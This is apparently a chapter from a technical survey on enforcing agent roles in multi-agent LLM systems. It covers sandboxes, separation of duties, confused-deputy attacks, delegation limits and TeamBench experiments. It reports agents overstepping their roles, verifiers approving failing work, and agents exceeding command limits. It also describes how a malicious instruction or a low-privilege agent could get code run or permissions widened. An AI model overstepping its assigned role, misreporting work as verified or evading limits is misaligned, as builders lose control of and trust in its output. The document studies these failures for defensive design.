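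*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes role-based restrictions for a market in which many agents trade services. Each agent would register its roles, such as "data analyst" or "code executor", and the market's software would use them to limit which services the agent could call and which database tables it could query. Job titles would therefore determine agents' permissions, unlike in ChatDev. Registration would achieve little if agents could claim any role, so someone else would have to approve their roles. The paper describes a proposal, not a working system, so it offers no evidence of how often agents would exceed their roles.

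Restricting an agent's tools prevents takeovers and permission breaches that require a tool the agent lacks, but not those it can carry out by writing text. For example, the ChatDev reviewer needed no tool to write the missing code, and an agent needs none to put an instruction in a message.

### Separate files and sandboxes

An agent may need a file tool for only some files. L3M gives each agent its own working folders, and its file tools reject any path that leads outside them, including through a link to another folder. L3M's standard shell runs commands in a sandbox without network access. In the earlier booking example, such limits would let the reviewer read the programmer's file but not overwrite it.

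Separate folders prevent an agent from breaching its permissions outside its own folder and from taking over another agent's work by changing that agent's files. They don't prevent it from doing the wrong work inside its own folder. In *CooperBench*, for example, one agent wrote its partner's part in its own copy of the program.

Waites uses a similar method to control what agents read. Each document has one of six visibility levels, and each agent gets functions that retrieve only documents at certain levels. The Corroborator can retrieve the source documents. The Critic can retrieve public documents, drafts and feedback, but not the sources, because Waites wants it to judge whether the draft makes its case to a reader who hasn't seen the evidence. The Critic can't open the sources, whereas a human reviewer could ignore an instruction not to look at them.

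The separation is incomplete because the feedback documents include the Corroborator's reports, which identify unsupported claims and so may reveal what the sources contain. The Critic could learn some of this second-hand without breaching any permission. To keep the Critic fully independent, the builder would also have to withhold those reports or remove any details that reveal the sources' contents.

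The system drafted the paper about itself, with Waites directing and correcting it. That is a reason to want an outside test of the claim that no agent can get around its limits.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means no single party can both prepare a consequential action and approve it. Eisenach and colleagues, again citing Saltzer and Schroeder, apply the same idea to private data: a process that can read the data shouldn't also be able to send it out.

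One of their examples divides the work of building and running a program between two agents. The builder can write source code and compile it into a runnable program, but has no permission to run that program. The runner can run the program but can't change it. If a malicious instruction leads the builder to write harmful code, the finished program does nothing until another party hands it to the runner. But compiling can itself run some code, so the builder also needs a sandbox.

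Tomašev and colleagues propose a comparable division for their market. An agent in the part that runs code couldn't directly call an agent in the part that holds data. Its request would have to go through a monitored gateway.

An approval must also apply to one exact version of the work. When a person approves a build script in L3M, the software stores a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any edit changes the hash and cancels the approval, so an agent can't get a harmless script approved and then replace it.

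These designs prevent an agent from taking over an approval that belongs to someone else, but they can't make the approver careful. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users accept about 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve them without thinking. Reid and colleagues suggest testing approvers directly by mixing some known bad requests in with the real ones and counting how many the approvers catch.

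### The confused deputy

A component with few permissions can sometimes get work done that it isn't allowed to do itself by asking a component with more permissions. Eisenach and colleagues call this the confused deputy problem, a name they take from a 1988 paper by Hardy. The deputy is the component that uses its wider permissions on the other's behalf.

Suppose the builder of the lighthouse pipeline removes the planner's code tool but gives the editor one for making title cards. The planner sends the editor a script and describes it as a title. The editor runs the script, which draws a lighthouse in the rain. The planner has given directions it wasn't assigned to give, and the editor has made footage, which is the generator's job. Yet the software allowed every tool call, because the editor has permission to run code.

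Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because training generally doesn't teach them to check whether an instruction's sender has the authority to give it. They suggest that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs. They also suggest that the system should check for authority before every privileged action, not just at the start, because permissions may change during a long task. In the lighthouse example, the software would have to check both whether the planner may order new footage and whether the editor may run code.

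### Permissions that an agent can pass on only in part

L3M enforces the first of these controls for agents that create other agents. An agent's permissions form its grant, which covers matters such as the websites it can reach, the files it can change and the agents it can message. When a parent asks for a new child, it also requests a grant for it. The software looks up the parent's own grant and accepts the request only if

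$$G_{\text{child}} \le G_{\text{parent}}$$

for every kind of permission. If the parent can reach two websites and requests three for the child, the software refuses the whole request instead of trimming it to two. A parent can issue grants to its children but never to itself, so it can't widen its own permissions or create a helper that has wider ones.

L3M treats the number of model calls in the same way. If a parent has a limit of $p$ calls, lends $c_i$ to each child $i$ and keeps $a$ for itself, then

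$$\sum_i c_i + a \le p.$$

A planner with a limit of 100 calls that lends 30 to each of two child agents has at most 40 left. Without this deduction, an agent could get round its limit by creating more agents.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the software makes these comparisons correctly. The proofs cover individual checks, but not the system as a whole or a grant that a person later widens. The rule sets only an upper limit, so a parent with needlessly broad permissions can pass most of them on.

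Limited delegation prevents a permission breach through a more powerful child, but not takeovers within a grant or unassigned direction along any permitted message route. It also doesn't fully solve the confused deputy problem. A child can message its parent by default, and the parent often has wider permissions, so the child could persuade the parent to act for it. One way to limit this is to restrict the child's reply to one of three words, as in the bug-report example. Eisenach and colleagues claim only to limit the damage. They assume that a model will obey a malicious instruction and ask what its grant would then allow it to do.

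### Advice for organisations in Australia

The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026. Much of the report's advice on permissions comes from how organisations already manage people. Reid and colleagues describe least privilege and separation of duties as established practices that organisations can extend to agents.

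They also suggest giving each agent its own identity and permissions, instead of letting it use a person's login or an account shared by several agents. Copies of the same agent should have different identities, so that investigators can tell which copy acted. When an orchestrator shuts down, the agents it created should shut down too. Time limits and caps on the number of agents would contain any that keep running.

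To prevent communication failures, Reid and colleagues suggest using the text each agent receives to state its role for each task, and using structured forms when agents hand over work. They rate structured forms among the most valuable technical investments for such failures, but they don't rank their suggestions by how hard each limit is to break.

The report offers these controls as options, so each organisation has to weigh the cost of a control against the harm a failure could cause. The department funded the work, but publication doesn't commit the government to any policy.

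### Permissions for the lighthouse pipeline

The table applies these methods to the lighthouse pipeline. The builder has replaced the planner's code tool with a checker that takes a clip's name and returns only its length and format. The pipeline software is ordinary code that runs outside the models.

| Component | May read | May write | May call | May approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request, the critic's reports | The shot list and prompts | The video generator, the clip checker | A clip, once the critic has reported on it |
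| Video generator | One prompt and any reference image | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Critic | One clip, its shot description, the user's request | Its own report | Nothing | Nothing |
| Editor | Approved clips, the shot list | The timeline | Tools to order and trim clips | Nothing |
| Pipeline software | All requests and outputs | The clips folder | The critic, then the editor | Nothing |
| User | The finished film | The request | The pipeline | The finished film |

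Suppose the generator again returns two bending lighthouses. The planner can write a program that draws a lighthouse, but it has no tool to run the program. If it put the program in a prompt, the generator would treat the code as a description of a shot. The planner also can't save a video in the clips folder, because only the pipeline software writes there, and it saves only what the generator returns.

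Removing either the planner's code tool or its access to the clips folder would keep its animation out of the film. With the tool but no folder access, the planner could still draw the lighthouse in its own workspace, but it couldn't pass the file to the editor. That would still waste time and count as a takeover under Yang and colleagues' definition, so removing the tool is the better solution. The editor's tools also need limits, because if they could draw shapes or run scripts, the editor could make the footage itself, or the planner could prompt it to.

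These permissions don't prevent a bad prompt. The user asked for a storm, but the planner might send the generator a prompt for a lighthouse on a calm evening, and the generator would probably return a calm sea. The planner would have done its job badly but stayed within its role, because its job is to write prompts, it is permitted to call the generator, and the prompt is in the right format.

In the original pipeline, the critic saw only the clip and the planner's description of the shot. If that description also mentioned a calm evening, the critic would have no reason to object. In the table, the critic may therefore also read the user's request, so that it can report the missing storm. The planner could still approve the clip, unless the builder has the software reject any clip below a set score.

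## Do enforced roles make teams work better?

The permissions in the lighthouse pipeline keep the planner's animation out of the film, but they don't necessarily make the film better. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforcement improves results by giving the same software and data tasks to teams with prompt-only roles and teams with enforced roles. Both passed about the same share of tasks. With enforced roles, one kind of overstepping was much rarer and another was more common.

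### How TeamBench separates the roles

TeamBench has 851 task templates, which generate 931 tasks with different file contents. Of the templates, 650 come from bug reports for open-source software, 30 use public datasets and 10 draw on published accounts of system failures. Kim and colleagues wrote the other 161. In these, some essential requirements appear only in the full specification, so an agent can't work them out from the code.

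Each team has a planner, an executor and a verifier. Each agent works in its own container, a closed environment that holds only the files and tools its role allows.

| Role | Can read | Can change | Can run commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The full specification and a short brief | Nothing except messages | No |
| Executor | The brief and the code | The code and its own test logs | Yes |
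| Verifier | The full specification, the code and the executor's test logs | The final verdict | No |

All three agents can message each other. No single agent can read the full requirements, change the code and approve the result, so the team depends on its members sharing information. The verifier can't run the program, so it has to judge it from the code and the executor's logs.

A script then grades the work. It gives a partial score for the checks that succeed, and a pass only if all of them do.

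### Five conditions and an index of teamwork

Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks under five conditions to measure what each role contributes.

| Condition | Agents | Who can read the full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent with every tool | That agent |
| Restricted | One agent with the executor's tools | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner, executor and verifier | Planner and verifier |
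| No planner | Executor and verifier | Verifier |
| No verifier | Planner and executor | Planner |

The difference between the solo and restricted scores shows how much an agent loses by not having the full requirements. The Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI) is the share of this loss that a team recovers:

$$\mathrm{TNI} = \frac{S_{\text{team}} - S_{\text{restricted}}}{\max(0.05,\; S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{restricted}})}.$$

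Suppose a solo agent scores 0.60 on a task and a restricted agent scores 0.30. Not having the requirements lowers the score by 0.30. A team that scores 0.45 recovers 0.15 of that, so its TNI is 0.5. A team that matches the solo agent has a TNI of 1, and one that does worse than the restricted agent has a negative TNI. The 0.05 prevents a tiny difference between the two single agents from producing a huge index. Kim and colleagues also exclude tasks with a difference of 0.05 or less from their summaries.

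In one task, a project written in several programming languages won't build, and only the specification shows which of three file layouts is correct. The team scored 1.00, compared with 0.45 for the solo agent, which had full access, and 0.10 for the restricted agent. The solo agent had spent most of its effort on the wrong part of the build. The formula gives a TNI of about 2.57, although the paper reports 2.00.

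The TNI measures how well a team does when the agent that edits the code isn't given the requirements. It doesn't show whether the agents kept to their roles. In a prompt-only team, a verifier that rewrote the whole program could raise the index.

### Prompts compared with permissions

Kim and colleagues planned 450 runs to compare prompt-only and enforced roles, using two versions of 25 tasks and models from three companies. In prompt-only teams, the agents shared their tools and message history. In enforced teams, each agent had its own container and history. In a third group, the agents had separate containers but shared a conversation.

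After exclusions, 400 valid runs remained. The third group lost 48 of its 150 runs, mostly because one model reached its usage limit. Its pass rate was 48.0% without the missing runs but 32.7% with them counted as failures, so Kim and colleagues treat that group as inconclusive. The table compares the other two groups.

| Measure | Prompt-only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
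| Runs that passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Average share of turns that broke a role rule | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Verifier attempts to edit the code | 256 | 72 |
| Executor planning events | 261 | 416 |

The difference in pass rates could easily be due to chance. But with about 150 runs on each side, a real difference of several points could go unnoticed, so the result doesn't show that enforcement has no effect on performance.

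With roles enforced, verifiers tried to edit the code 184 fewer times, but executors planned 155 more times. These changes in overstepping nearly cancel out, which helps explain why the overall share of turns that broke a rule barely changed.

The two oversteps do different kinds of harm. A verifier that edits the code then has to judge its own work. In the enforced teams, the remaining 72 attempts should have failed because the verifier could only read the code. An executor that makes its own plan takes a decision away from the planner, and file permissions can't stop it because a plan is only text.

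Kim and colleagues don't explain why executors planned more. One likely reason is that an executor in an enforced team sees only the brief and the messages it receives, so it has to work out the rest. In a separate analysis of 792 runs, the planners' messages contained an average of 79% of the specification's essential terms, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and their results. An executor could have met a requirement without repeating its wording, so these figures may understate how much of the information reached the executors.

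The planning count may also include behaviour few people would object to, such as an executor listing its next three edits. The enforced teams had separate message histories as well as separate permissions, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused either change.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

A verifier that can't edit the code may still be a poor judge of it. Kim and colleagues tested this by putting Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini into the three roles in all 27 combinations. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs.

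Verifiers gave a verdict in 1,083 of these runs. They approved 384 (49.4%) of the 778 submissions that failed the grading script, but rejected only 20 of the 305 that passed. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of the failing submissions it judged, Haiku 60% and Gemini 77%.

The other 942 runs had no verdict, because of software errors, time limits or verifiers that hadn't finished. If all of these count as failing submissions that the verifier rejected, the approval rate falls to 22.3% (384 out of 1,720). The 49.4% figure covers only the verdicts that verifiers gave. The lower figure is closer to what a builder would see if the system refused any work without a verdict, although that system would also block good work whenever the verifier crashed.

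Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the grading script. On tasks whose grading passed an audit, verifiers approved 38.7% of failing submissions, which is lower but still high for a quality check.

Haiku often approved work without looking at the executor's evidence. Gemini often repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. Other verifiers edited the code instead of judging it. The design of the role probably also contributed to these failures, because a verifier that can't run a program will miss faults that a simple test would reveal. The judger in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, by contrast, can run commands to check the evidence.

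Removing the verifier even raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points over 155 tasks. But every agent in that experiment ran on Gemini-3 Flash, the model that approved the most failing work. On a separate set of 90 tasks, Gemini-3 Flash teams passed 25.6% with a verifier and 27.8% without one, while Claude Opus 4.7 teams passed 37.8% with a verifier and 33.3% without.

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) reanalysed TeamBench's published runs for six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. Heng counted passes, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged partial scores and used fewer models, so both results can be right. The conditions Heng compared also used different amounts of computation, so some of the loss may have come from having fewer model calls. Together, the results suggest that a verifier's value depends heavily on the model in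 that role.

Combining models could also save money. A team with Gemini as planner and Haiku in the other two roles passed 26.7% of its runs for $20.52, while an all-Haiku team passed 22.7% for $39.58. The ranking of the 27 combinations changed a lot between versions of the tasks, so these results don't establish which combination is best.

### Where teams helped and where they hurt

On the 155 tasks, the full team scored only 0.5 points higher than the solo agent on average, which could be chance. Kim and colleagues divided the tasks by the solo agent's score into five equal groups. In the lowest group, where the solo agent scored 0.22 or less, the team scored 15.7 points higher. It scored 8.8 points higher in the second-lowest group, but 6.8 to 10.1 points lower in the other three.

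Kim and colleagues conclude that a team's structure helps an agent that is making little progress, but that a verifier can spoil work that was already going well. For example, on a bug in the web framework Django, the planner and executor scored 0.33 without a verifier. In the full team, the verifier read a promising fix and asked for an overly cautious safeguard. The executor overdid the change and broke an existing test, and the score fell to 0.25.

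The paper attributes the losses to "Verifier edits", but verifiers in enforced teams can't edit the code. The losses more likely came from the verifiers' feedback, as happened in the Django task.

Part of the pattern may be statistical. Kim and colleagues grouped the tasks by the solo agent's scores, then compared those same scores with the team's. If the solo agent's score varies from run to run, the lowest group will include unlucky runs and the highest group lucky ones, so a second attempt would tend to score higher in the lowest group and lower in the highest, with or without a team. Results did vary in the experiment with 27 combinations, where 28.9% of outcomes changed between versions of the same task. A second solo run on every task would show how much of the 15.7 points comes from the team.

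The results for individual models also cast doubt on the benefit of teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the 90 tasks alone and 27.8% as a full team, but a single Sonnet agent without the full specification also passed 27.8%. Haiku passed 12.2% alone, 28.9% as a team and 31.1% as a single agent without the full specification. An agent shouldn't do better with less information, so something other than working alone probably lowered the solo scores. Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, passed 35.6% alone and 37.8% as a team. Newer models can probably do more of these tasks alone, which would leave less for a team to add.

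### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also had 18 people work on TeamBench tasks in 40 sessions. Some worked alone, some worked as verifiers with an AI planner and an AI executor, and some formed teams of three people with the same separate permissions as the agents.

| | Alone | One person with two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
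| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Submissions the verifier approved | No verifier | 16 | 11 |
| Submissions that passed every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean partial score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The human verifiers in the three-person teams approved all 11 submissions, but none of the submissions passed every check. The true number of passes may be higher, because Kim and colleagues graded the work later and couldn't fully recreate one of the tests. Several submissions were nearly complete, and the median partial score was 0.83. Even so, the human verifiers were no stricter than the models.

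In surveys, though, team members rated the value of the verifier at 3.75 out of 5, slightly higher than anything else about their team. Of 32 responses about what had affected the result most, 17 named time pressure, 14 named information missing across roles, and only four named missed verification. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the failures of the AI verifiers. But people who had just approved unfinished work probably didn't know they had missed anything, so their answers are weak evidence that they checked it well.

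The people who worked with two agents often approved the result within a few minutes, so putting a person in the verifier's role doesn't guarantee a careful check. The study is too small to compare people with models precisely. The three-person teams also had mostly hard tasks, so their lower scores don't show that dividing the work made people perform worse.

### Unclear roles in human work

Research on human organisations offers far more data, but it mostly concerns whether people understand their roles. According to QIC-WD's research summary *Role Stress*, employees face role ambiguity when they are unsure of their responsibilities, the behaviour expected of them and the standards for success, and role conflict when the requirements of their job are incompatible.

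In *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, Tubre and Collins (2000) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated a correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance. People with less clear roles tended to perform somewhat worse, with the correlation accounting for about 4% of the differences in performance. The correlation varied with the type of job and with who rated the performance. For role conflict, it was only −0.07, which they considered negligible.

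A later and larger analysis found much the same. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) covered 169 samples with 35,265 employees in total. It estimated correlations with job performance of −0.24 for role ambiguity and −0.10 for role conflict.

Zhou and colleagues cite Tubre and Collins to support their role clarity score for AI agents, writing that role ambiguity and role conflict significantly reduce team performance. This overstates the finding for role conflict. Tubre and Collins studied job performance, not team performance, and Gilboa and colleagues explicitly excluded measures of group performance. An employee can do well in a team that fails, so neither analysis shows that clear roles improve a team's results.

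Some of the likely causes don't apply to language models either. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that unclear roles cause stress, which people then spend time and energy coping with. There is no reason to assume the same of a model. A simpler cause could apply to both employees and models, which may do the wrong work if they don't know what their jobs include. Zhou and colleagues' experiment gives only modest support for this, since program quality improved much less than overstepping fell.

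The comparison provides even less evidence about enforcement. An employee can know exactly what the job involves and still have keys to every office. The human studies support writing clear role descriptions, but they don't test whether restricting people's access to what their roles require would improve performance.

Strict limits may also hurt performance. Gilboa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between performance and "situational constraints", such as unsuitable machinery or inadequate supplies. This is as strong as the correlation for role ambiguity. A verifier that has to judge a program without running it has a clear role but lacks a tool it needs.

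### The case for strict roles

The most obvious reason to enforce roles is to keep the agent that checks the work independent of the agent that does it. TeamBench shows that permissions can preserve this separation by preventing the verifier from programming, but also that a separate verifier may still approve half of the failing work it judges.

Strict roles also make responsibility easier to trace. In an enforced TeamBench team, only the executor can write code, so a developer who finds a fault knows which agent put it there. In a prompt-only team, any of the three agents could have done it. But the permissions don't show who asked for the change. In the Django task, the executor broke the test after a request from the verifier, and a developer would need the messages as well as the file history to see that.

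The best evidence for enforcement concerns limiting damage. Heng gave teams running on GPT-6 Sol a TeamBench task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. Without enforcement, all five teams exceeded it, using 57 to 72 commands. Showing the agents a live count reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When software refused every command after the twentieth, no team exceeded the limit, and the average partial score was 0.87, compared with 0.86 without enforcement. No agent was in charge of the shared limit, so exceeding it wasn't clearly an overstep by any one of them. The experiment still shows that a limit can hold without an obvious loss of quality, although there were only five runs per version.

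A limit works only if it covers the kind of spending the task measures. In an earlier version of Heng's experiment, the software counted a different kind, and the extra control made no difference to the results.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar benefit for a customer-service agent with a refund limit. A system called Skilder, which gives agents tools according to their roles, enforced the limit in all ten runs with each of six models. None of the three alternatives, including a multi-agent system with an added policy, enforced it in any run. These results show which designs had a working limit, not how often an agent would have tried to exceed it.

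Some models did worse under the limit. Qwen 3.5 122B behaved as intended in nine of ten runs in the ordinary multi-agent system, but in only one of ten with Skilder. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from nine to ten. A builder who restricts an agent's tools therefore needs to check that the particular model can still do its job.

### The case against strict roles

Strict roles can prevent one agent from fixing another's mistakes. The ChatDev reviewer overstepped its role when it wrote the missing part of the cultural-facts program, but the programmer had handed the program over unfinished. Under a strict rule, the reviewer would have had to send it back to the programmer, which had already failed to complete it, and the user might have got nothing if the programmer failed again.

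In TeamBench, prompt-only teams passed 2.2 percentage points more tasks than teams with enforced roles, a difference that could be chance. If verifiers in prompt-only teams had often rescued failing programs, the difference should have been clearer. Some of the 256 attempted edits may have repaired faults while others introduced new ones. Kim and colleagues don't report how many did either, so we still don't know how much teams lose when verifiers can't rescue programs.

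Separation also requires more communication, and information can get lost on the way. The executor in TeamBench needs the planner to pass on requirements that a solo agent can read directly. The three-person teams also often named missing information as a reason for their difficulties. These problems come partly from TeamBench's rule that the executor may not read the specification. A builder could let every agent read the requirements and still allow only one to change the code.

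Another objection to teams in general is that dividing a task into roles adds work for little benefit if one agent can do the whole task. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) cites an experiment in which a planner, an executor and a critic did no better than a single agent that made the same number of model calls. It also cites a finding that many of the reported efficiency gains from teams come from tasks that one agent could handle. For such tasks, a builder can avoid takeovers between agents by using only one. That agent may still need limits on what it can do, and an independent check may be worthwhile if a mistake could delete customer data or send money.

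The case for enforcement is therefore strongest where a single wrong action could do serious damage, and weaker where the worst result is a badly written comment. Many systems have both kinds of work, so a builder can make some roles stricter than others.

### Proposing a change without making it

A builder can keep some of the benefit of rescues by letting a component propose work outside its role but not apply it. For example, a reviewer could write a correction and save it as a proposal. The programmer would then test it and decide whether to use it. The programmer's file wouldn't change without the programmer's review, and the record would show which component wrote the correction and which accepted it.

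This requires changing the reviewer's role as well as its permissions, because a reviewer told only to comment would still overstep by drafting the correction. The instructions should also specify whether the programmer has to follow a proposal, because a model could easily treat a suggestion as an order.

In the Django task, the verifier only sent a request, but the executor followed it and broke a working part of the program. It would be safer for the executor to run the existing tests before and after a proposed change, and keep the old version if the new one did worse. The verifier could also run tests in its own copy of the program, which would give it better evidence without letting it alter the submission.

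Heng tried a related safeguard on another TeamBench task. The software accepted an approval only if the verifier had passed the work and a visible test had succeeded when rerun. With this rule and enforced limits, unsupported approvals occurred in two of five runs, compared with all five in the ordinary team. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that builders can improve verdicts by requiring evidence for them.

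Someone has to read each proposal, so an agent that makes too many can delay the rest of the team. Proposals also help little in an emergency if the agent with the power to act has stopped responding. A builder could plan for that by naming in advance a substitute that would take over only after a fixed delay.

In the lighthouse pipeline, the planner could report that the generator had failed twice and suggest a simple animation for the storm shot, including the code, which it has no tool to run. The pipeline would then ask the user whether to try the generator again, accept an animation or leave the shot out. This takes longer than letting the planner decide, but the user would know before the film was finished that the storm might be an animation.
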